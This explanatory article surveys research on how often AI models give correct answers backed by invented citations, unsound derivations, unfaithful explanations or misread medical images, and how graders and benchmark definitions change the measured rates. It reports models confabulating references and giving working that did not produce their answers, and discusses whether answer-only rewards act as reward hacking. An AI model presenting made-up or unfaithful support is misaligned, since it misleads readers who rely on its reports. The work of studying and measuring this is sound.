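# How often correct answers from AI models rest on false or invented support

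## What counts as a correct answer with bad support

When asked a question, a large language model usually gives more than the bare answer. It may add a derivation, a list of references, a description of an attached image, or an account of what it did to find the answer. All of this is support, meaning the grounds a reader has for accepting the answer. An answer can be right even when its support is wrong, and researchers have measured how often this happens in mathematics, physics, medicine, law and scientific referencing.

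The simplest version is a true sentence with an invented reference behind it. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a yearbook that nobody ever published. The sentence is true and the reference is worthless. A near relative turned up in the US Tax Court in October 2024. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of legal decisions involving AI errors, lists *Thomas v. Commissioner*, in which the court struck out a lawyer's memorandum over its citations while noting that it had stated the law accurately. (The three faulty citations there misrepresented case law; the database does not class them as invented cases.)

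Wrong arithmetic can also produce the right number. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem whose solution is the probability 7/22, but which asks only for the sum of the numerator and denominator, 29. A solver who wrongly arrives at 9/20 also reports 29, because the numerator is two too large and the denominator is two too small.

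In medicine, the support is often a description of a picture. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis in a quiz question from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but failed to recognise that the two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease process (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*).

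### The four combinations

Answers and support can each be good or bad, which gives four cells.

| | Support sound | Support flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | A valid derivation reaches the right number | An invented reference, cancelling slips or a misread image accompanies the right answer |
| **Answer wrong** | An accurate citation points to a document that is itself mistaken | A miscalculation carries through to the result |

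This section is about the top-right cell. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, call it "valid answer, invalid reasoning" and built a set of test problems that all fall in it. Scoring only the answers separates the top row from the bottom row but doesn't distinguish between the columns.

In practice, an answer counts as "right" if it matches the reference answer, which can itself be wrong. The expert review in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in one condensed-matter set. Grading against a mistaken reference answer gives credit to models that reproduce the mistake and denies it to models that avoid it.

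Writers on the subject often call invented support "confabulated", meaning that the text presents something made up as if it were real, without implying anything about intent. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asks whether training pushes models towards fake references but does not claim that the models set out to deceive. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, likewise treat the errors they found in physics solutions as ordinary mistakes.

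### Three different faults

"Bad support" covers at least three things, and studies often count them together.

Support can be false, as when a reference does not exist, a sum does not add up, or a description mentions something the image does not show. An American lawyer cited four cases from ChatGPT for a single point of law, and the judge found that one of them, *In re Jager*, "does not exist", according to PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT*. This category needs a rule for near misses. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or journal as real, but counts a real title attached to another real work's authors as fabricated, because no work has that combination of title and authors.

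Support can also be true but fail to establish the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a document praising the city's nightlife. The document is real and may be accurate, but it doesn't show that Berlin is the capital. Similarly, a solver might test a mathematical rule on 1, 2 and 3, see that it holds, and declare it true for every number. Each check is correct and the rule may be too, but the checks don't prove it.

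It is not always clear which answers belong in this category. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, look for solutions in which a shortcut replaces the step that a problem was meant to test. They ask whether the shortcut stands in for an essential step, whether it bypasses the ability under test, and whether the reasoning independently establishes the answer. The same technique can pass in one problem and fail in another. Trying out candidate roots is fine where trial is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, but recalling an answer that fits only some of the constraints is not. These are sensible tests for bad support, but one of the paper's own examples is harder to classify. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated their size, searched for primes near that estimate and multiplied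 candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it skips the intended number theory. Yet a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves that the answer is correct. The solution's only fault, if it has one, is that it does not show the skill the problem-setter wanted to see. A rate built on this definition therefore measures something somewhat different from how often the stated argument would fail to convince a careful reader.

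A problem from Sun and colleagues raises the same doubt. Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The planted solution cites made-up principles and says that the number of trucks must be 20, since 20 and its double make 60. Sun and colleagues classify this as circular, but GPT-6 Astra, acting as grader, gave it full marks on the ground that the check is valid. The solution is dreadful, but the grader had a point, because the solution does contain that check among the jargon.

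The remaining fault is an unfaithful explanation, which does not describe how the model reached its answer, whether or not what it says is true. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose the model cites a document that does say Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have drawn the answer from its training and then attached the first text that agreed. The output is identical in both cases, so only an experiment on the model can help tell them apart.

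Unfaithfulness is best kept separate from flawed support. An unfaithful explanation can still be true and sufficient, in which case it works just as well for checking the answer but is much less useful for predicting how the model will do on the next question. Conversely, a trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before or with its answer, can accurately record a bad calculation.

Sometimes the support for a correct answer has all of these faults at once. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, x = 73. The working is false and does not establish 73, and the model almost certainly did not get 73 from it.

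Two sets of instructions to human graders show most clearly how much the choice of definition matters. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues asked graders to find the first step that asserts something false, and told them not to mark a step down merely because a proof was missing. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) told graders to fail a solution that reaches its answer without the essential steps, but allowed them to overlook minor errors that do not affect the result. A solution that skips an essential step but says nothing false therefore passes the physics rubric and fails the mathematics one. A complete solution with one minor false remark fails the physics rubric but can pass the mathematics one. Neither rule is unreasonable, but the rates from the two studies measure different things.

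### How much the error matters

An error is load-bearing if the stated argument for the answer fails without it, and incidental otherwise. A rough test is to correct the error and check whether the argument still leads to the same answer.

Yeadon and colleagues sorted their right-answer errors into four classes along these lines:

- *Repaired or exploratory.* One solution stated the wrong rank for a matrix, calculated the right one several steps later, and went on from there.
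- *Side claims.* Another misdescribed the phase of a transmitted wave when the question asked only for its amplitude.
- *Errors the answer survives.* A third used a wrong factor, always plus or minus one, in each of two matching parts of a calculation. Multiplied together the two wrong factors gave one, and the final expression came out untouched.
- *Load-bearing errors.* Asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute, a model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but because of the added mass. Take away the confusion of amplitude with frequency and nothing in the solution supports the answer.

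Load-bearing errors were by far the rarest class in that sample, so a single rate that combines all four classes can sound more alarming than it should. Other researchers classify errors differently. *InT* (2026), a paper on teaching models to repair their own reasoning, counts a factual or logical mistake as a "critical error" only if it disrupts the line of reasoning and no later step corrects it. Jin and colleagues had physicians grade each part of an explanation as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the middle grade for image descriptions that miss minor details or contain small inaccuracies. Any single rate drawn from such a scale depends on how one counts the middle grade. The syphilis case shows why that choice is difficult. The model misjudged how the two lesions were related, but it cited several pieces of evidence for its diagnosis, so the diagnosis may not have rested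 on that mistake.

### The rates and their denominators

Let *N* be the number of questions, *C* the number answered correctly, and *F* the number of those correct answers whose support is flawed. Then

$$\text{final-answer accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{flawed-support rate} = \frac{F}{C},$$

$$\text{joint accuracy} = \frac{C-F}{N} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{flawed-support rate}).$$

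Joint accuracy is the share of all questions that get both a correct answer and sound support. Wang and colleagues call it manual accuracy. Ren and colleagues call it derivation-adjusted accuracy, but they judge support by their definition of a shortcut instead of by whether it is "flawed".

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and gives flawed support for 20 of those 80. Its accuracy is 80%, its flawed-support rate is 25% (20 of 80), and its joint accuracy, the share of questions with both a correct answer and sound support, is 60%. The flawed-support rate is easy to confuse with rates calculated over all 100 answers. The same 20 answers are 20% of that total, and if the 20 wrong answers also have flawed support, as most wrong answers presumably do, the share of all answers with flawed support is 40%.

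Whether a study counts references or answers matters as much. Suppose each answer has five references and each reference has an independent 10% chance of being bad. The chance that all five are good is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so about 41% of answers contain at least one bad reference. Two studies of the same answers could then report 10% and 41%, and both would be correct. Independence is a strong assumption, however. The share of answers with a bad reference would be only 10% if bad references always came in complete sets of five, and 50% if no answer had more than one. Converting a per-reference rate into a per-answer rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

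Naboulsi marks a whole answer as bad if it contains at least one fabricated reference or cites a real work that does not support the claim. A model that cites more therefore has more chances to fail. So does a model that writes more, which is why Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Longer derivations also have more chances to fail. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a twelve-step derivation contains an error about 11% of the time.

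### Why benchmarks score only the answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, which developers use to compare models. Usually a program extracts the final answer from the model's output, compares it with the reference, and awards a point if they match. Wang and colleagues explain that this method is used because it is efficient, inexpensive and fully automated. Checking the working has none of these advantages, and Ren and colleagues needed 21 doctoral-level experts to label 300 solutions.

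Answer-matching is also more objective, in that graders agree more often. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two models. The two sets of labels nearly always agreed on whether the final answer was right, but when both marked a step as faulty, it was the same step only about half the time.

The obvious way to cut the cost is to use a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's support is sound. A judge is measured by its sensitivity, the share of flawed cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound cases it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless because its specificity is zero. A judge can also fail by checking the answer again instead of the argument. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three judges kept accepting solutions at their usual rates after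 the researchers altered a number in the middle of the working, as long as the final answer stayed correct.

The measurements therefore come from several kinds of study. Mathematicians, scientists and clinicians have read support line by line, which gives the most reliable labels but the smallest samples. Model judges have covered far more solutions, with less certain labels. Training experiments change what a model is rewarded for and compare the effects on its answers and its working. Evidence-removal tests repeat a question without its image or document, so they show more about where an answer came from than about whether its support is true. Citation audits check each reference, and audits of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) compare the actions a model reports with the record of what it did. Not all of these studies give a flawed-support rate in the strict sense.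 Naboulsi's study, for example, counts bad references across all answers, whether or not the claims they accompany are true.

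## Experts checking the working in mathematics and science

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from physics. To test how well models check each other's reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They chose physics questions that needed no image, required several steps of reasoning instead of recall, and had an exact answer, which makes guessing harder. After they ran a pilot and removed ill-posed questions, 79 remained. Each model answered each question once, in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions.

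The models got 154 of the 237 right, or 65%, after the researchers corrected some faulty reference answers. Of these correct answers, 24 had at least one error in the working, a flawed-support rate of 15.6%, so joint accuracy was 55%. Most of the errors did little harm. Eight were in exploratory passages or in steps that the model later corrected, seven were in side claims, and seven were algebra or arithmetic slips that happened not to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions, 1.3% of the correct answers.

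### How the physicists labelled the solutions

Annotators recorded whether each solution's final answer was right and which numbered step was the first to contain a false statement. In an example from their instructions, the problem states that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution has it falling from 2R, and step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule because deciding which error mattered most would have required a second, less reliable judgement. Because the label does not distinguish a fatal error from a trivial one, they had to sort the 24 cases by severity afterwards.

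Physicists with relevant expertise read 174 of the 237 solutions, and there were not enough resources for them to read the rest. Separately, two models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing labels that GPT-5.5 had produced independently. The lead author then combined the physicists' labels with the models' labels and settled disagreements without knowing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models.

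On the solutions that both had assessed, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time about the final answer and 79.3% of the time about whether the working contained any error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. In 16 of the 24 right-answer cases, the lead author decided where the first error was, so the details of most of these cases depend on one reader. The labellers also had the reference answers, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge could make subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss.

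### Two lucky answers

One of the two failed arguments comes from the solution to the violin question in the previous section. Part of that question was whether the last member of the group (μ, a₂, f₂) moves up or down. The solution argued from the amplitude a₂ instead of the resonance frequency f₂, but its answer was right because the frequency does fall. A random guess would get that part right half the time.

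The other question is about theories with extra dimensions of space. If a dimension is curled up very small, a single field appears as a series of particles of increasing mass, known as Kaluza–Klein modes, and an eigenvalue fixes the mass of each. The task was to count the eigenvalues of the spin-2 modes below 14. The solution used a supersymmetry argument to conclude that every eigenvalue except zero occurs exactly twice, and then put a wrong frequency into the calculation. Its count of three consisted of the zero mode and one pair. The two eigenvalues in the supposed pair are actually different, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is the right count. A threshold of 11.8 would have exposed the mistake, because the right count would then have been two, and one zero mode plus exact pairs always gives an odd number.

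Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and Yeadon and colleagues present them only as illustrations. Treating the 154 correct answers as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.4% to 4.6% for the share with a failed argument and about 11% to 22% for the share with any error. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because up to three solutions answer the same question and so are not independent.

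The 1.3% may also be too low, because a missing proof did not count as an error. The 130 clean solutions therefore include any that skipped steps but reached the right answer without saying anything false. But the 15.6% would fall under a less strict rule. Leaving out the exploratory and repaired errors reduces the 24 cases to 16 (10.4%), and leaving out the side claims as well reduces them to nine (5.8%).

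### Competition mathematics, and choosing among many solutions

Wang and colleagues did count missing steps. Their human annotators failed a correct answer if the solution skipped essential steps or contained a logical error, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. The solutions came from two families of open models, Meta's general-purpose Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics. The problems came from three benchmarks: 100 high-school competition problems from MATH, 90 problems from three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 100 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

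An earlier version of the paper gives an example of each fault, some much worse than others. The worst is a Llama solution to an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. Wang and colleagues reproduce all seven of its steps, which describe how to solve the problem (find a formula, simplify it, calculate a ratio) without doing any of it. The solution then gives the correct answer, 245, with no calculation to support it.

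The logical error is more interesting. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that f takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, solved for the coefficients, and got 8x² − 8x + 1, which gives a total of 17. It then checked that this quadratic stays within the bounds. The check proves that 17 is possible but not that nothing larger is. The missing half is short:

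$$a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) - 4f(\tfrac12), \qquad b = 4f(\tfrac12) - 3f(0) - f(1), \qquad c = f(0).$$

Since each value of f is at most 1 in size, a and b are at most 8 in size and c at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 17. The steps in the model's solution are correct, but they don't justify its confident claim that 17 is the maximum.

The miscalculation and the misunderstood concept are much milder. One solution needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 and put the sum at 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. Another needed the last digit of a tower of powers of 24 and made the tower too short, but the last digit is still 6 because every even power of 24 ends in 6. With either error corrected, the argument reaches the same answer. The annotators were allowed to overlook minor errors but evidently did not think these were minor enough. The resulting rates therefore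 include both serious and harmless errors, much as the 15.6% in physics does.

Wang and colleagues report their most precise rates for two small Qwen-based models on the AIME problems. Each model wrote 256 solutions to every problem, and a reward model, which scores solutions for quality, picked one, a procedure known as best-of-N. One of the models, Oat-Zero, was trained with rewards only for correct final answers.

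| Model | Correct answers, of 90 | Flawed among them | Flawed-support rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 25 | 4 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | 27 | 7 | 25.9% | 22.2% |

Oat-Zero is two problems ahead on final-answer accuracy but one behind on joint accuracy, so the two measures can rank models differently. However, three extra flawed solutions are far too few to show that the training caused them.

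In the larger comparison, the general-purpose Llama models had higher flawed-support rates on AIME than the mathematical models. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, because it skipped steps and made logical errors more often. The largest Qwen model's rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. Its flawed solutions were also longer on average than the full set of its solutions with correct answers, by about 63% on MATH, 20% on AIME and 45% on Omni-MATH. Length cannot fully explain the rise in the rate, because the flawed solutions were shorter on average on Omni-MATH than on AIME, yet the rate was much higher on Omni-MATH.

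Generating many solutions and selecting the best did not eliminate the bad ones. As the number of solutions per problem grew, accuracy and joint accuracy both generally rose, but a gap between them remained. The gap also remained when a reward model guided the search one step at a time instead of choosing among finished solutions.

The effect was stronger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N solutions has the right answer. With the largest Qwen model on AIME, pass@N was far above best-of-N when a program checked only the answers. The gap was much smaller when people also required sound working, so many of the extra problems that pass@N counts as solved had no solution with sound working. Luck would produce this pattern, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and the model gets 256 attempts at each problem.

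### Harder problems, higher rates

The link with difficulty was already visible in 2024. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise look for the first error in 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Exactly half of the solutions had correct final answers.

| Problem set | Level | Correct answers read | With an error in the working | Rate |
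|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The rate went up with difficulty for every model, and no single model was much worse than the rest.

This need not mean that models reason more carelessly on hard problems. Let s be the chance that a model reaches the right answer by sound working, and u the chance that it gets there by unsound working. The flawed-support rate is then

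$$\frac{u}{s+u}.$$

If u stays at 3%, the rate is about 3% on an easy set where s is 90%, and about 23% on a hard set where s is 10%. This suggests that the rate on a fixed set of problems should fall as models get better at solving them, unless u rises too. If it does fall, rates for old models are a poor guide to new ones.

### Right answers without acceptable proofs

By 2025 the leading models were getting most contest answers right, so researchers could ask how often those answers came with a proof that a contest judge would accept. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. The judges graded more than 5,000 model-written proofs. For 112 problems with a checkable final answer, they saw only solutions with the correct answer.

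Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy on these problems. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof. If that is a share of all questions, as the size of the drop suggests, o3's final-answer accuracy was near 89%, and about one third of its correct answers lacked a valid proof.

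Readers usually had no warning that a solution was wrong. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions across the whole corpus, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

Inequalities show why a right answer can be so much cheaper than a proof. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IneqMath by turning proof problems into questions with a short answer, such as the best possible constant. One of its training problems asks for the largest C such that, for all real a, b and c,

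$$d(a,b)+d(b,c)+d(c,a)\ \ge\ C, \qquad \text{where } d(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2}.$$

Setting a = b = c = ½ gives the correct minimum, 3√2/2. A proof also has to show that no other choice makes the sum smaller, which the reference solution does using Minkowski's inequality. A solver who tries only the symmetric case still gets full marks for the answer.

The 200 test problems were new ones by olympiad medallists. A selection of the results shows how little the two kinds of accuracy had to do with each other:

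| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | Implied flawed-support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |

The least accurate model in this table has the highest joint accuracy. Each solution here had a limit of 10,000 tokens. With a higher limit, o3's joint accuracy levelled off at around 31%. Logical gaps were the most common fault, followed by generalising from special cases.

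These rates are less reliable than the ones from human readers. Four model judges each checked the working for one kind of fault, and a solution had to pass all four. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. Three judges matched the labels at least 91% of the time, but the one checking arithmetic matched only 71% of the time. Since one false alarm is enough to fail a sound solution, joint accuracy may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. But false alarms would have to be very common to explain all of a gap of 50 or 60 points.

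Problems that ask only for a proof have no final answer that a model could get right by luck. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 such problems, using another model as the grader, and the best scored no more than 60%.

### Newer models

The mathematics results all describe models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't be taken as current rates. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* notes that frontier models have since helped to resolve longstanding conjectures. Its corrected scores for GPT-5.6-Sol are 78.7% on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 87.2% on a condensed-matter benchmark. But those scores accept any response with the right final answer, so they don't show how often correct answers rest on flawed support.

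The paper does document the opposite case, where sound working is followed by a wrong answer. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol found the three correct symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. Each time, it then added their reciprocals, but the question asked for the sum of the factors.

For newer models, the best estimate from close reading is the 15.6% in physics. This is well below the 2024 rates for olympiad mathematics, as one would expect if better models rely less on luck to reach correct answers. But the subjects differ, and so do the rules for counting errors. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the validity of the solution, and Yeadon and colleagues did not. Under a broader definition, the rate can still be high for frontier models. Experts who labelled 300 solutions for Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 35.2% of them.

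Reasoning models write a long stretch of thinking before a shorter answer, so checkers have two pieces of working to read. Wang and colleagues studied AIME solutions by an early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. In two of the 69 solutions with correct final answers, the written answer contained an error although the thinking before it was correct. A large share of the written answers left out so much that it was hard to tell whether the reasoning was sound.

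### Where expert readers disagree

Reading line by line allowed Yeadon and colleagues to separate two failed arguments from 22 lesser errors. It works less well for locating the exact step where a solution goes wrong. In their pilot, six annotators independently marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the working contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was wrong (64% if answers one step apart count as agreement). They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. In the main study, a third of the 24 errors in solutions with correct answers were exploratory or later repaired, so how such errors are treated matters to the overall rate.

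Zheng and colleagues had three experts read each solution, adding a fourth and fifth if necessary until three agreed. They discarded any solution on which three never agreed. The whole process removed about 30% of the solutions, which may well have affected the rates. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the sound ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. If flawed solutions were also more likely to be discarded for lack of agreement, the 51.8% is too low. Some of the discarded solutions may simply have been borderline.

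Judging a whole proof as valid or invalid is easier, but judges still make mistakes. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.905. That hardly matters for o3, which lost almost 30%, but it matters a good deal for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 8%. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Most proofs had only one judge, so they may look slightly better than they are.

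## Clinicians checking image descriptions behind correct diagnoses

Checking a description of a scan or a skin lesion takes a clinician, who can look at the image and knows what matters in it. Jin and colleagues set the pattern for such studies when they tested GPT-4V, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that shows a picture and offers five answers. GPT-4V got 81.6% right and physicians without reference materials got 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With reference materials, physicians got 95.2%.

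The physicians then graded GPT-4V's explanations and found flaws in the explanations for 60 of its 169 correct answers (35.5%). GPT-4V therefore gave a correct answer with an unflawed explanation on about 53% of all questions. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. These figures add up to more than 35.5% because some answers had flaws in more than one part.

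Blind guessing can't explain much of this. If GPT-4V knew some of the answers and picked at random from the five options on the other questions, it would have to know 77% of the answers to score 81.6%, and lucky guesses would make up less than 6% of its correct answers. Most of the flawed explanations probably came with answers that were based on something real, such as part of the image or the wording of the question.

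### How the physicians graded

GPT-4V was prompted to write three labelled sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning that used both to reach an answer. One physician from the relevant specialty, who had the journal's answer and explanation, gave each section one of the three grades. An image description was incorrect if GPT-4V missed a key element, misread the image or mentioned something that wasn't there.

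Jin and colleagues don't say whether "flawed" includes the middle grade, "partially correct", but their grading guide suggests that it does. The guide defines incorrect reasoning as badly flawed and leading to a wrong conclusion, so reasoning that led to a correct answer should not receive that grade. If the physicians followed the guide literally, the 12.4% with flawed reasoning were all graded partially correct, and the 35.5% includes some fairly minor faults. In one published example, about pupils that respond better to a near object than to light, GPT-4V chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar and has a very different cause.

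A second physician also graded the explanations for the 34 internal medicine questions. Jin and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.47 for image description, where most of the flaws were. Other physicians could easily have arrived at a different rate. Sampling error alone gives the rate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 43%.

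Among the nine physicians, those who answered more of the questions correctly themselves also found more hidden flaws (rank correlation 0.92). Jin and colleagues suggest that the two abilities are related. If so, the weaker physicians probably missed some flaws and the true rate of flaws is higher than 35.5%. But each physician graded 13 to 34 questions from a different specialty, so differences between the specialties could also explain the correlation.

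### Error rates for single steps

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, MedThinkVQA, built from published radiology teaching cases. Each of its 720 test cases has a short clinical history, five possible diagnoses and an average of about eight images. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right diagnosis in 57.2% of cases. Clinicians did so in 77.1% of a sample of 96 cases.

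Two medical experts checked explanations for 50 cases, divided into 202 short steps. They found errors in 44 steps (21.8%), 34 of which involved misreading an image. The steps came from explanations of both correct and wrong answers, so 21.8% is not the rate of flawed support behind correct answers alone. Yao and colleagues separated the two for a much larger set of steps, but they used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge instead of a clinician.

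| Model | Wrong steps behind correct answers | Wrong steps behind wrong answers | Wrong critical steps behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 592 of 3,903 (15.2%) | 917 of 2,522 (36.4%) | 52 of 1,264 (4.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 63 of 337 (18.7%) | 208 of 444 (46.8%) | 3 of 103 (2.9%) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 58 of 247 (23.5%) | 165 of 360 (45.8%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 91 of 376 (24.2%) | 315 of 698 (45.1%) | 5 of 102 (4.9%) |

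The GPT-5 figures cover the whole test set, and the others cover 100 cases each. A critical step is one that the judge considered critical to the diagnosis, so an error in it is roughly an error that the diagnosis depends on. For every model, correct answers had errors in critical steps much less often than they had errors of any kind.

Misread images are also the type of error least associated with wrong answers. In GPT-5's explanations, image errors were about 2.4 times as frequent per step when the answer was wrong as when it was correct. The ratio was nearly 4 for reasoning errors and more than 4 for errors of medical knowledge.

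None of these rates is comparable with GPT-4V's 35.5%, which counts answers instead of steps. GPT-5's explanations averaged about nine steps. If each step behind a correct answer had an independent 15.2% chance of being wrong, about 77% of correct answers would contain at least one wrong step, or fewer if errors cluster. The limit is firmer for critical steps, because 52 wrong steps can affect at most 52 answers. GPT-5 got 341 cases right in a run that showed it 80% of the images, and its accuracy rose as it saw more of them, so probably no more than about 15% of its correct answers contained a wrong critical step.

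That limit depends on how accurately GPT-5 graded the explanations. It was grading its own, it worked from the written captions and findings, and it was told to accept any reasonable analysis. But its labels agreed well with those of the two experts (kappa of 0.84 with one and 0.70 with the other).

In a published example of good reasoning, GPT-5 correctly identified a mass in the chest wall as a hibernoma, a benign tumour of brown fat. Its explanation described "avid" enhancement, meaning that the mass took up a lot of contrast dye, whereas the case record describes slow and uneven enhancement. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, since one is about strength and the other about timing. However, Yao and colleagues credit the explanation with noticing the slow enhancement when it never mentions speed, and a strict grader might have marked the description as incomplete.

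Another of their experiments suggests that a model's written description poorly reflects what it gets from the images. On a sample of 200 cases, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 percentage points when it received an expert's summary of the images. Its accuracy fell by between 7 and 9.5 points when it first wrote its own description and then used that alongside the images. If descriptions omit or distort information that the model can otherwise use, some correct answers will come with bad descriptions that they didn't depend on.

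### Correct categories with the wrong explanation

In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) separated correct answers from wrong ones, but used a program instead of clinicians to check the explanations. They asked four small open models to read mammograms and give a category, a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation. One task used BI-RADS, a standard scale from 0 to 6 that guides the patient's next steps. The program worked out which category each explanation named or implied. The researchers then grouped responses four ways, by whether the answer and the explanation each matched the reference label.

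For MedGemma-4B on 5,106 mammograms, the answer and its explanation were both right in 34% of the responses that the program could interpret and both wrong in 56%. Since 42.4% of the answers were right, about 8% of responses combined a right answer with an explanation that pointed to a different one, which is about a fifth of the correct answers.

The figures are higher in a second dataset of 14,303 exams, where 36.8% of MedGemma's answers were right but only 20.9% of its explanations pointed to the right category. Even if every right explanation accompanied a right answer, 43% of the right answers would have had a wrong explanation. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which got 15.4% of answers and 2.3% of explanations right, the figure is at least 85%. The program agreed with a human reader on only 81% of a sample of 120 explanations, so some of these mismatches will be its mistakes.

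The program also misses cases in the other direction. InternVL3-8B correctly put one mammogram in category 0, which means the assessment is incomplete and the patient needs more imaging, but its explanation described a normal breast, which is category 1. The program still counted the explanation as agreeing with the answer. MedGemma also described the breast as normal, put it in category 1 as that description requires, and lost the point. Nam and colleagues report that such mismatches between findings and categories were common, but don't count them.

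All four models were bad at this task. On BI-RADS, all four did worse than a program that always picks the most common category would have. When the researchers shuffled the options and added filler choices, MedGemma changed 77% of its answers on the first dataset. Many of the correct answers were therefore probably luck, and the rates are weak evidence about stronger models.

An explanation can also be right by chance. On the second dataset, Lingshu-7B's explanations pointed to the right category 57.6% of the time, although only 10.3% of its answers were right. But 62.1% of those exams were in category 1, so always reporting no abnormality would have been right slightly more often.

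### Description errors across all cases

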